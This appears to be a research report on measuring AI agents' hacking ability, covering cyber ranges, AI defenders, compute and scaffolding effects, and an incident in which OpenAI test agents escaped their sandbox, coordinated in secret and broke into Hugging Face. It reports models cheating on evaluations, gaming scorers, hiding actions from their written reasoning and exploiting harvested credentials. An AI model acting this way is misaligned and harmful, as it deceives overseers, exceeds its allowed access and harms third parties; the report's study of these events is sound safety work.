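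The lack of human defenders is a more serious gap. Zero Energy's protective software could block some actions automatically, but nobody investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. A 15-hour attack gives a security team plenty of time to do all three. Separate results from Irregular suggest that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over Sol may be smaller when stealth matters. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% on short exercises in evading detection, compared with 100% and 85% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. Zero Energy did little to test evasion and mostly tested the skills in which Astra had improved.

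The goal was also narrow. Recovering an administrator's password data shows the attacker could control the research systems, but a real intruder would still have to find the valuable files, copy them out or cause damage, and perhaps stay hidden for months. Some of this would be easy with administrator rights on an unmonitored network, but AISI's test provides no direct evidence about any of it.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or directions from a human expert might improve them. That is right for the conditions AISI tested. But the test did not include an alert security team, which could make the models do worse, so the results are not a floor on performance against a company that has one.

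### Does the result support the "Critical" rating?

AISI says its findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical for cybersecurity. It cites the condition that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The evidence is stronger for some parts of that condition than for others.

The models clearly worked without human help, and AISI told them what to achieve but not how. Their research is good evidence that the strategy was new, at least to them. Calling the network "hardened" is also mostly justified. Experts designed it, outsiders reviewed it, and it had many recommended protections, though it lacked Credential Guard and recent updates.

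The evidence is weakest for the "end-to-end" part of OpenAI's condition, because the models could skip the first stage of the attack and the test stopped once they had control. The condition also refers to "targets", while AISI tested only one network. OpenAI had additional evidence from a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the rating did not depend on Zero Energy alone.

The result would have been enough to reject the opposite claim, that these models can break into a company only if someone has left a known flaw. The models would have to solve the next version of the range from outside to show that they can carry out the whole attack. Showing that they can do so against hardened targets in general would require success on several networks designed by different teams.

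## How much do active defenders reduce an agent's success?

Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching when the Astra models broke into Zero Energy. In the few experiments that add defenders, their effect ranges from none to complete prevention. The largest reductions came from closing off machines early, and there is much less evidence about catching an intruder during an attack.

### What a defender adds

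An active defender changes the network while the attack is under way. It first has to notice traces such as failed logins or network scans. It can then end the intruder's session, disconnect a machine, delete an account or change passwords. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an automated defender with two layers. Simple rules act on single unambiguous events, and a language model then determines what else needs doing.

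Noisy methods are riskier against an active defender. If an agent tries thousands of passwords, the defender may cut off the agent's existing access and disable the passwords it stole.

Time matters too, because each extra hour gives defenders another chance to catch the intruder. Suppose they have a 5% chance per hour of noticing and removing it. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape removal 45% of the time, compared with 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. The 5% rate is invented, but the example shows how two models with perfect scores on an undefended network could perform very differently on a defended one.

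### The same networks with and without defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first checked that their attacking agent was competent by testing it on two Hack The Box networks where nobody can install a defender. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags on a two-machine network in 77 minutes. On a 15-machine network, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. Another run reached 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions, so the researchers credited it with only 14.

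They then used MHBench, an open-source platform of simulated networks, in one-hour sessions. Without defenders, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks. The researchers added AI defenders to two of those networks, using either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model called alias2-mini, and tried three strategies. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | 6-machine network (6 flags) | 30-machine network (30 flags) |
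|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18–21 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The attacker captured nothing in any of the eight runs where defenders covered the whole network, which is unlikely to be luck. The cheapest of these defences cost $1.31. A defender on a single machine achieved little because the attacker could use an identical, unprotected machine instead.

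However, the defenders on the larger network succeeded by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company can't do that for long. The defenders had instructions to keep services running, but the researchers report no measure of whether they did.

This omission could change the result. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), some of the same researchers had AI agents attack and defend machines in contests. Defenders patched successfully 54.3% of the time, but only 23.9% if the service also had to stay available, and 15.2% if they had to prevent every intrusion. Attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time, so the defenders' apparent advantage depended on what counted as a successful defence.

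The last experiments used two more complex networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs military and government exercises. One simulates a technology company and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, session 1 | 6 of 13 | 5.1 hours |
| Company | None, session 2 | 11 of 13 | 4.2 hours |
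| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12.2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4.8 hours |
| Healthcare and government | None, four sessions | 3, 8, 3 and 16 | 4.2, 11.4, 10.1 and 22.3 hours |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6.9 hours |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4.7 hours |

(The count of 16 includes machines outside the original 15.)

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in attacker success to 0–55%. The 55% appears to come from dividing the 6 machines lost under Opus 4.6's defence by the 11 lost in the attacker's better undefended session. The range leaves out the weaker results, including alias2-mini's defence of the company network, where the attacker did as well as it had without a defender.

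### Does the design isolate the effect of defence?

The design measures the combined effect of the defenders' advantages and actions. The defenders had administrator access and, on the CYBER RANGES networks, full documentation and a 30-minute head start. They hardened machines as well as watching for intruders. On MHBench, they finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag when there were no defenders. The complete prevention there is therefore mainly evidence that quick hardening works.

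On the company network, results varied even without a defender. The attacker took over 11 machines in one undefended session and six in the other, though some workstations had crashed in the session with six. It also took over six when Opus 4.6 was defending, so the fall from 11 to six could be luck. The time to a successful attack roughly tripled under Opus 4.6's defence, from 4.2 to 12.2 hours, but this too compares one defended session with the attacker's better of two undefended ones.

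The clearest example of detection and response comes from the healthcare and government network. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block and took over no machines in that time.

But alias2-mini also lost no machines on that network, even though it never noticed the attack and had put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before the experiment, protected the machines. With no defender present, the attacker had needed about 48 hours in total to take over the whole network, and it took over only three machines in its shortest session. Comparing zero with three is fairer than comparing zero with sixteen, and it leaves a much smaller difference that the defender could account for.

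Fast detection alone was not enough. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed suspicious activity after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. Opus 4.6 changed passwords, which slowed the attacker, but it left a default login active on the monitoring system, where the attacker found the new passwords.

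A better design would run four versions of each network: with no defence, with hardening only, with detection and response only, and with both. Each version would need several sessions of equal length, with simulated employees whose work the defenders must not interrupt.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested automatic protections by giving agents the same 128 tasks with built-in security controls switched off and then on. The tasks involve keeping access to a system after breaking in. The controls lowered success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, leaving them at 5.5% to 13.3%. On the Rasch scale, the controls made the tasks about 0.9 to 2.2 units harder, depending on the agent. Agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and repeated the command with small changes. No defender was responding to them, so the experiment doesn't show how much further a security team would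 lower success.

### What happened in AgentCyberRange?

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tested six combinations of model and agent software on two kinds of task. The web tasks contain 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, and 18 of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. The internal-network tasks use eight ranges with 156 machines, of which only 43 are on an intended attack path. The rest are decoys or supporting services that take up an attacker's time. Agents started with only an address and had up to two hours per task.

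| Model | Web tasks | Internal-network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

These are averages over three attempts, and Claude's internal-network figure excludes 12 trials that ended in refusals. GPT-5.5's success rate on the internal networks rose to 46.3% when it had details of the network's layout and weaknesses.

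Four of the eight ranges require agents to get past defences. Some have antivirus software, and some have an AI defender that reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter it and quickly regain access, so blocking known malicious files may only delay an agent. But the agents also repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs. A security team that acted on those warnings might have stopped them.

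These results do not show how much the defences lowered success, because Liu and colleagues did not run the same ranges without the defences. A low score on a defended range could equally come from a longer attack path or better-hidden credentials.

### Do rankings carry over to defended networks?

No experiment covered here has properly tested whether active defenders change how models rank. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used only one attacking model against their defenders. In AgentCyberRange, the models finished in almost the same order on web and internal-network tasks, which suggests that some skill carries over between kinds of attack. But GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 1.5 points to almost 17, so the gaps between models can change a lot even when their order is stable.

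The comparison in *CyberPersistBench* of agents with defensive controls on and off suggests that defences can shrink those gaps between agents. Without the controls, the agent whose success rate fell the most must have solved at least 35% of the tasks, while the agent whose rate fell the least can have solved at most 27%. With the controls on, the best and worst agents were only 7.8 percentage points apart, or about ten of the 128 tasks, so differences between agents ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance.

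An undefended test also doesn't measure stealth. Suppose agent A completes 80% of undefended attacks and agent B completes 50%, and both need ten hours. If A is noisy and defenders have a 20% chance per hour of removing it, its success rate falls to about 9%. If B is quieter and that chance is only 2%, it still succeeds about 41% of the time. Real models may not differ this much in stealth, but skill at breaking in doesn't always come with skill at hiding, as Irregular found when it tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

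A ranking from undefended ranges is still useful for ruling agents out, because an agent that can't get through an unwatched network will seldom do better when somebody is trying to stop it. For example, alias2-mini captured no flags when it attacked the MHBench networks. But when agents nearly always succeed without opposition, their ranking is a poor guide to which would succeed against a security team.

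### Are AI defenders a fair stand-in for human teams?

AI defenders are a reasonable way to put pressure on an attacker in a repeatable test, but their results don't show how well a human security team would do. An AI defender with control of every machine can harden a whole network within minutes. Human staff usually have to work around colleagues who need those machines, and may need permission to disconnect them. They also have to pick out the real attack from a day's worth of harmless alerts, whereas the networks in these experiments had few ordinary users to set off such alerts.

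An experienced human team may do better in other ways, since it would be less likely to protect the wrong machine or lock itself out. SecurityBrief reports that leading models also fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders in a benchmark from the security company Simbian. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate what a human team would achieve, and none included one for comparison.

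The attackers were unrealistic too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that they think their results overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes AI attackers that leave traces standard monitoring tools could pick up, but it leaves to future work how many of those traces would lead to a reliable alert.

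Larger budgets may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more hacking challenges as their budgets grew, while the strongest models came close to their best performance on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. A defence that holds against an attacker with a small budget may therefore fail against one with a larger budget, even if the defender's budget grows too. However, those tests measured attack and defence separately, so the attackers' extra activity carried no risk of detection.

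### What should an incident report say about the defence?

For a real break-in, such as the one at Hugging Face, the most useful information would be a timeline of when the agent got in, when the first alert appeared, when somebody looked at it, when the defenders acted, and when the agent lost access. A long delay between the alert and the first look is a weakness in the target, but a delay before the first alert is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been quiet or the monitoring poor. The incident report therefore also has to cover which machines were monitored and whether the monitoring would normally have detected the agent's methods.

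Readers also need to know what the defenders did and how the agent responded. An agent that finds another way in after the defenders change the passwords and disconnect its first machine has shown much more capability than one that worked undisturbed for the same number of hours. If the agent got back in because the defenders missed an exposed credential, that again suggests a weak target. The report should mention any services the defenders had to shut down, since they may not be able to disconnect everything next time.

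Finally, the report should record whether the defenders stopped other attempts by the same agent and how each attempt ended, for example because the agent reached its goal, lost access, ran out of budget or gave up. If nobody was monitoring the affected machines, the best comparison is with results from undefended ranges, even if the victim employs a large security team.

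## What besides skill and weak defences can produce a success?

A report that fully describes the target and its defenders can still mislead readers about the model's capability. The attacker may have paid for an unusually long attempt, or used software that did part of the work. The model may have remembered the answer from its training, or reached the goal by a route that required a different skill. An expert may have steered the attack, or the agent may have had a head start like the one in Zero Energy.

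### Compute budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on its short hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 points per doubling, or 2.1 Rasch units in total, without any change to the model.

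The pattern also holds for longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two scenarios, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI observed no plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill for this.

Later results qualify the "no plateau" finding. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. But on The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

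Longer tasks need more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for one minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so measured progress depends partly on the cap.

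An incident report should therefore state how many tokens the attacker used. If a model got in after using 50 million tokens and readers assume it used 2 million, they may overestimate its skill by about two Rasch units. A criminal could easily afford the larger number, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of spending. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model built a working browser attack in 29 hours, then took 12 more to adapt it to the official release, which had some protections the first version lacked. Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents at once. If all of them had worked throughout, the first 29 hours would have amounted to more than 1,800 agent-hours. A useful report gives the tokens used, the cost and the number of agents, and includes failed attempts.

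### Tools and scaffolding

The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, runs the model's commands and controls what it can remember. Some scaffolds also contain ready-made attack techniques or decide which approach to try next. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a scaffold can contribute by keeping the model fixed at GPT-5.2 and adding one layer of software at a time.

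| Software | Web tasks solved | Separate machines taken over (of 13) | Machines taken over in a company network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With interfaces to 38 security tools and stored expert knowledge | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With a planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a memory store as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The full system gained about 1.6 Rasch units on the web tasks. Better tools helped most on these short tasks but made no difference on the company network, where the agent had to keep track of passwords and choose between routes. The planner and memory store helped there. These are best-of-three results. The experiment also added the layers in one fixed order, so it doesn't show what the memory store would add without the planner.

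The software was much less helpful when the agent needed a new idea. One machine used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The planner abandoned that route after three failed attempts because it couldn't tell whether the problem was difficult or impossible.

Simply adding more tools may achieve little. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares two versions of the same attack software. The version with 30 tools scored 55 points, and the version with 115 tools scored 58.

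Better models may need less help from the software around them. *Cochise* (2026) describes how researchers gradually replaced complex scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. In an earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst of five older systems on the web tasks shrank from 12 points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5. But the newer system still led the older ones by at least 24 points with GPT-5.2, so a strong model can benefit greatly from well-designed software.

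On a harder target, the choice of model mattered far more. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, along with the patch for each flaw. Agents earned credit for each stage of building an exploit. GPT-5.5 passed an intermediate stage on 13 flaws in a plain set-up, 22 with automated coaching, and 20 with OpenAI's own Codex software. But it reached the final stage, running code of its choice, on only one flaw, and only with Codex. Mythos Preview reached that stage on 18 flaws in the plain set-up.

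This comparison doesn't rule out that specialised software could contribute a lot, because neither the coaching nor Codex was designed for browser attacks. With the same coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate-stage count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. An incident report should therefore name the software as well as the model.

### Remembered answers

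By September 2026, ExploitBench could no longer measure the strongest model's full ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The scoring gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, so a perfect score doesn't mean Astra succeeded every time. OpenAI also suspects the scores are inflated because the model may have learned about old flaws during training.

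In one attempt, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but couldn't build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different published flaw that the test version also contained, and used that to run its own code. Anyone who saw only the score would have credited Astra with solving the original problem.

A remembered solution is hard to tell from skill because the final attack may look the same. An agent that remembers a solution may look more skilful, since it makes fewer mistakes along the way. Its memory is useful to an attacker whose targets haven't patched the flaw, but a success that relies on it is little evidence that the agent could exploit a flaw it had never seen.

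OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much Astra had relied on memory, because the new test also requires attacks on official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may not allow an attacker to run code.

The comparison between the models is more informative, although the compute budget affected it. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns and reports that Sol scored 11.5% under looser limits. Using the higher score reduces Astra's lead from 2.4 Rasch units to 1.6, though the lead would be somewhat larger if the limit also held Astra back.

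A separate test, SRE-Bench, supports a gap of about that size. Models must work out how compiled programs behave, using 19 privately written programs that shouldn't appear in training data. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and Sol solved 55.9%, a difference of about 1.8 units. Memorization may have inflated Astra's perfect score, but it doesn't easily explain Astra's lead over Sol.

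### Shortcuts

An agent can also succeed by breaking the rules of a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is prohibited or outside the scope of the task. All five models in the analysis attempted it in cyber evaluations, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

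| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI used another language model to detect cheating attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods have a large influence.

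These figures count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised the models' scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes no successful cheating has inflated its published results. A failed shortcut could lower a score by using up tokens the agent needed for the real task.

When a shortcut works and nobody notices, the agent gets credit for a skill it may not have, as when GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks by looking up the answers online. The shortcut may still demonstrate a different skill. For example, an agent that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test system has shown some, possibly considerable, ability to find and use weaknesses.

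The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a capability estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lower figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had kept trying, while the higher one includes work Sol didn't do. Leaving out the runs would discard results from some of the most informative tasks.

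Investigators can't rely on the agent's own account to find out what happened. A record of the commands it ran is better evidence. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. In 40% of Sol's cases, its written reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action.

A real break-in has no intended solution, so investigators only have to grade the route that the agent took.

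### How much does each factor change the estimate?

In the earlier worked example, a success on the hard target raised the chance that the agent was strong from 20% to 72.5%. Suppose those figures assumed a standard budget and standard software. The table shows how the estimate changes if the analyst learns one more fact. It uses the 2.1 units from AISI's budget example and the 1.6 units from the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

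| New information about the success | Change in the estimate of skill | Chance that the agent is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 72.5% |
| The budget was much larger than standard | Down | 44% |
| The budget was much smaller than standard | Up | 82% |
| Specialised software helped the model | Down | 51% |
| The software was much more basic than standard | Up | 81% |
| There is a 10% chance that the model remembered the answer | Down | 49% |
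| The agent took a shortcut that any agent could have taken | Down | 20% |

The row on memory assumes that either kind of agent would certainly get in if it remembered the answer. Evidence that the flaw became public only after the model's training would rule out memory and return the estimate to 72.5%. The shortcut leaves the estimate at the original 20%, because using it is not evidence about the skill in question. If the shortcut was difficult, the analyst should raise the estimate of whatever skill it required.

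The budget and software effects may overlap, so an analyst shouldn't simply add them. For example, an agent may need a memory store to make good use of a long attempt. If both effects applied in full, the chance that the agent is strong would fall to 27%.

A small budget also makes a failure less informative. Under the standard conditions, a failure on the hard target lowers the chance that the agent is strong from 20% to 12%. With the much smaller budget, that chance falls only to 18%, because even a strong agent would usually run out of tokens before getting in.

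## What do the break-ins by AI developers' own agents show?

Between January and July 2026, agents running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations that nobody had intended as targets. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests with safeguards disabled. Developers keep records of the commands their agents run, so the attacking side of these incidents is unusually well documented, but much less is public about the targets' defences.

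### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of what followed, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

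Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

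Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because some of the flaws in ExploitGym can't be exploited. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. They then went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

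Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, which servers called workers open and process. The agents don't appear to have managed to register their own accounts, so they began by using other people's.

| Step | What the agents used | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining the right to upload datasets | 14 users' credentials, left in a public dataset | Exposed credentials |
| Reading private files on a live worker | A flaw in how the service processed datasets | New discovery |
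| Running commands on workers, eventually 41 of them | Another flaw in the same service | New discovery |
| Taking full control of an underlying machine | Permissions that the worker's account already had | Broad permissions |
| Gaining administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together | A credential that a compromised worker could read | Harvested credential |
| Reaching code repositories, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system | More credentials collected along the way | Harvested credentials |

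The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

### Which steps required skill?

Only two of the six steps in the table required the agents to discover a flaw. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the later escalation into twelve smaller steps. In ten, the agents only read credentials or data. In the other two, they used what they had read to issue themselves new access tokens. Delinea sells identity security, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise credentials, but OpenAI's chronology fits the same pattern. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* also concludes that nearly every move after the first code execution relied on credentials the systems accepted or permissions they had already granted.

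Under the Rasch model, such steps add little to the evidence. Suppose all the steps were independent, the two discoveries each had a difficulty of 3, and Delinea's twelve steps each had a difficulty of −3. The two discoveries would make the break-in 111 times as probable for the strong agent (θ = 3) as for the modest one (θ = 0). The twelve easy steps would multiply that ratio by only 1.7.

The conclusion then depends on how hard the two flaws were to find, which nobody has measured. If their difficulty was 0 instead of 3, the likelihood ratio for the discoveries would fall from 111 to 3.6. An analyst who initially gave the agent a 20% chance of being strong would then raise that estimate to 48% instead of 96.5%.

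Some evidence suggests the flaws were not exceptionally hard to find. The service had to open files from strangers, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes data processing as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The flaw that let the agents run commands was a familiar type, in which software treats text from a user as instructions. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Hugging Face's staff also thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws.

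However, a list of twelve steps makes the attack look simpler than it was, because it includes only the route that worked. The agents took about 17,600 actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of those actions failed. Someone reading the list afterwards doesn't have to choose between thousands of possible next moves, as the agents did.

Having many agents can partly replace skill in such a search. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 99.9%. The real agents' chances weren't independent, since they ran similar models and read each other's messages, but the example shows why the group's success is a poor measure of what one agent can do. The agents also shared what they learned, so one discovery was enough for all of them. After one agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers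 and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to pursue the attack.

METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test but would give the others useful information. However, the milestones METR lists mostly involve tampering with the test, so they aren't direct evidence that a lone agent would have failed at Hugging Face.

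The size of the group also matters when interpreting the 13 hours. If 500 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 6,500 agent-hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. Some of that work was certainly duplicated, but an attacker with a single agent shouldn't expect the same pace.

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the exploit that ran commands on a Hugging Face worker, but the company's systems denied its requests for wider access. Agents running the research model obtained administrator-level access. The research model may have been better at getting around obstacles, but the comparison is loose because Sol played a smaller part and the two models were not given equal time or information.

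### How well was Hugging Face defended?

OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", meaning well-secured live systems. Hugging Face's systems had no deliberately planted vulnerability, but their defences had gaps. Accounts on its worker machines had more access than they needed, and one credential gave access to other machines.

After the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws in dataset processing and put stricter controls on what could run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place over a weekend, so this change suggests that the response had been slower than it should have been.

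Other defences worked. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. The agents proposed a change to a private code repository, but it never became part of the product. Anzenna, a security company, points out that the controls that worked made an action impossible, while those that failed depended on somebody noticing. Overall, Hugging Face looks like an ordinary technology company with reasonable security and some serious weaknesses, so it is generous to call it "hardened".

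Hugging Face's own monitoring system detected the attack by connecting several suspicious signals. The system uses a language model to separate real threats from harmless alerts. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they first read files from a worker.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity by agents in OpenAI's research network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found that its agents had held the credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had stolen.

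### A leap in capability or a failure of basic security?

OpenAI regards the incident as a critical change in what attackers can do without human direction. Willison concluded that the best models, without guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a specialist in Linux and container security expresses surprise at how good agents already are at finding routes that combine several vulnerabilities.

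Willison's conclusion is too strong. One successful attack can't show that a model would find every available exploit, and most of the agents' actions led nowhere. Models have also left more than a fifth of the tasks in ExploitGym unsolved, and nobody has shown that all of those tasks are impossible.

Several security specialists blame poor security instead. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He argues that OpenAI put agents trained to find and exploit flaws into an environment not designed to contain hostile code. Immersive Labs' *The robot did it* (2026) emphasises weak isolation, credentials with too much access, and the freedom the agents had once they were inside.

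Horatau's argument better explains how the agents reached the internet than what they did at Hugging Face. A weak agent can escape a badly designed test environment as easily as a strong one, but it would probably not have found new flaws in a live service. Immersive Labs' criticism applies more directly to the intrusion, and the list of harvested credentials supports it, but broad permissions only help an attacker who has already got in.

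Both sides also have an interest in how the attack is explained. If it required a leap in capability, OpenAI's failure to contain it looks more excusable. Security companies can use the attack to advertise their protection if it exploited familiar weaknesses.

A third view comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. On this view, the agents were highly capable, but the incident wasn't much of a surprise, and someone who already thought they were strong has little reason to change that estimate. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence and on how capable the model is, but disagree about whether the incident was important news.

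The METR assessment can't settle the dispute because the extent of the compromise and the quality of the safeguards were outside its scope, and its researchers couldn't run the research model. It does correct one claim about capability, OpenAI's statement that the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives". The agents attacked to find a general way to fool the scorer, and METR found that they still had none by 13 July.

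The conclusion that fits the evidence best is Hugging Face's own, quoted by Willison, that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more routes and replace failed ones faster. The record supports the claim that a large group of agents, without human direction, can find new flaws in a moderately defended live service and combine them with harvested credentials to gain administrator-level access within a day. It doesn't show that one agent could do this, or that the group could do it to a company that had followed recommended practice on permissions and credentials.

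The break-in also doesn't show how often a model would choose to attack. OpenAI later found that models attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym less than one-hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who didn't think the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said.

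### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three found among 141,006 test runs. In each case, Claude was given a capture-the-flag task built by Irregular. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so it didn't need any skill to reach the internet.

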